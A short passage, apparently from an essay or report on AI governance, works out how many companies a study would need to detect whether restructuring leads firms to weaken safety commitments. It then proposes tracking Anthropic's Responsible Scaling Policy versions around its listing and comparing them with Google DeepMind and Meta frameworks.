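A convincing study would need many more signatories than the twelve that have a framework they could weaken. Suppose 30 per cent of ordinary companies weaken a commitment in a given year and restructuring doubles that to 60 per cent. Researchers would need about 42 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

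With so few companies, following one through a restructuring may be more informative than comparing groups. Anthropic is a good candidate because its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a public changelog and took effect four months before the company's listing. Researchers could compare that version with the one in force a year after the listing, and check whether Google DeepMind and Meta changed their own frameworks in the same direction over the same period.
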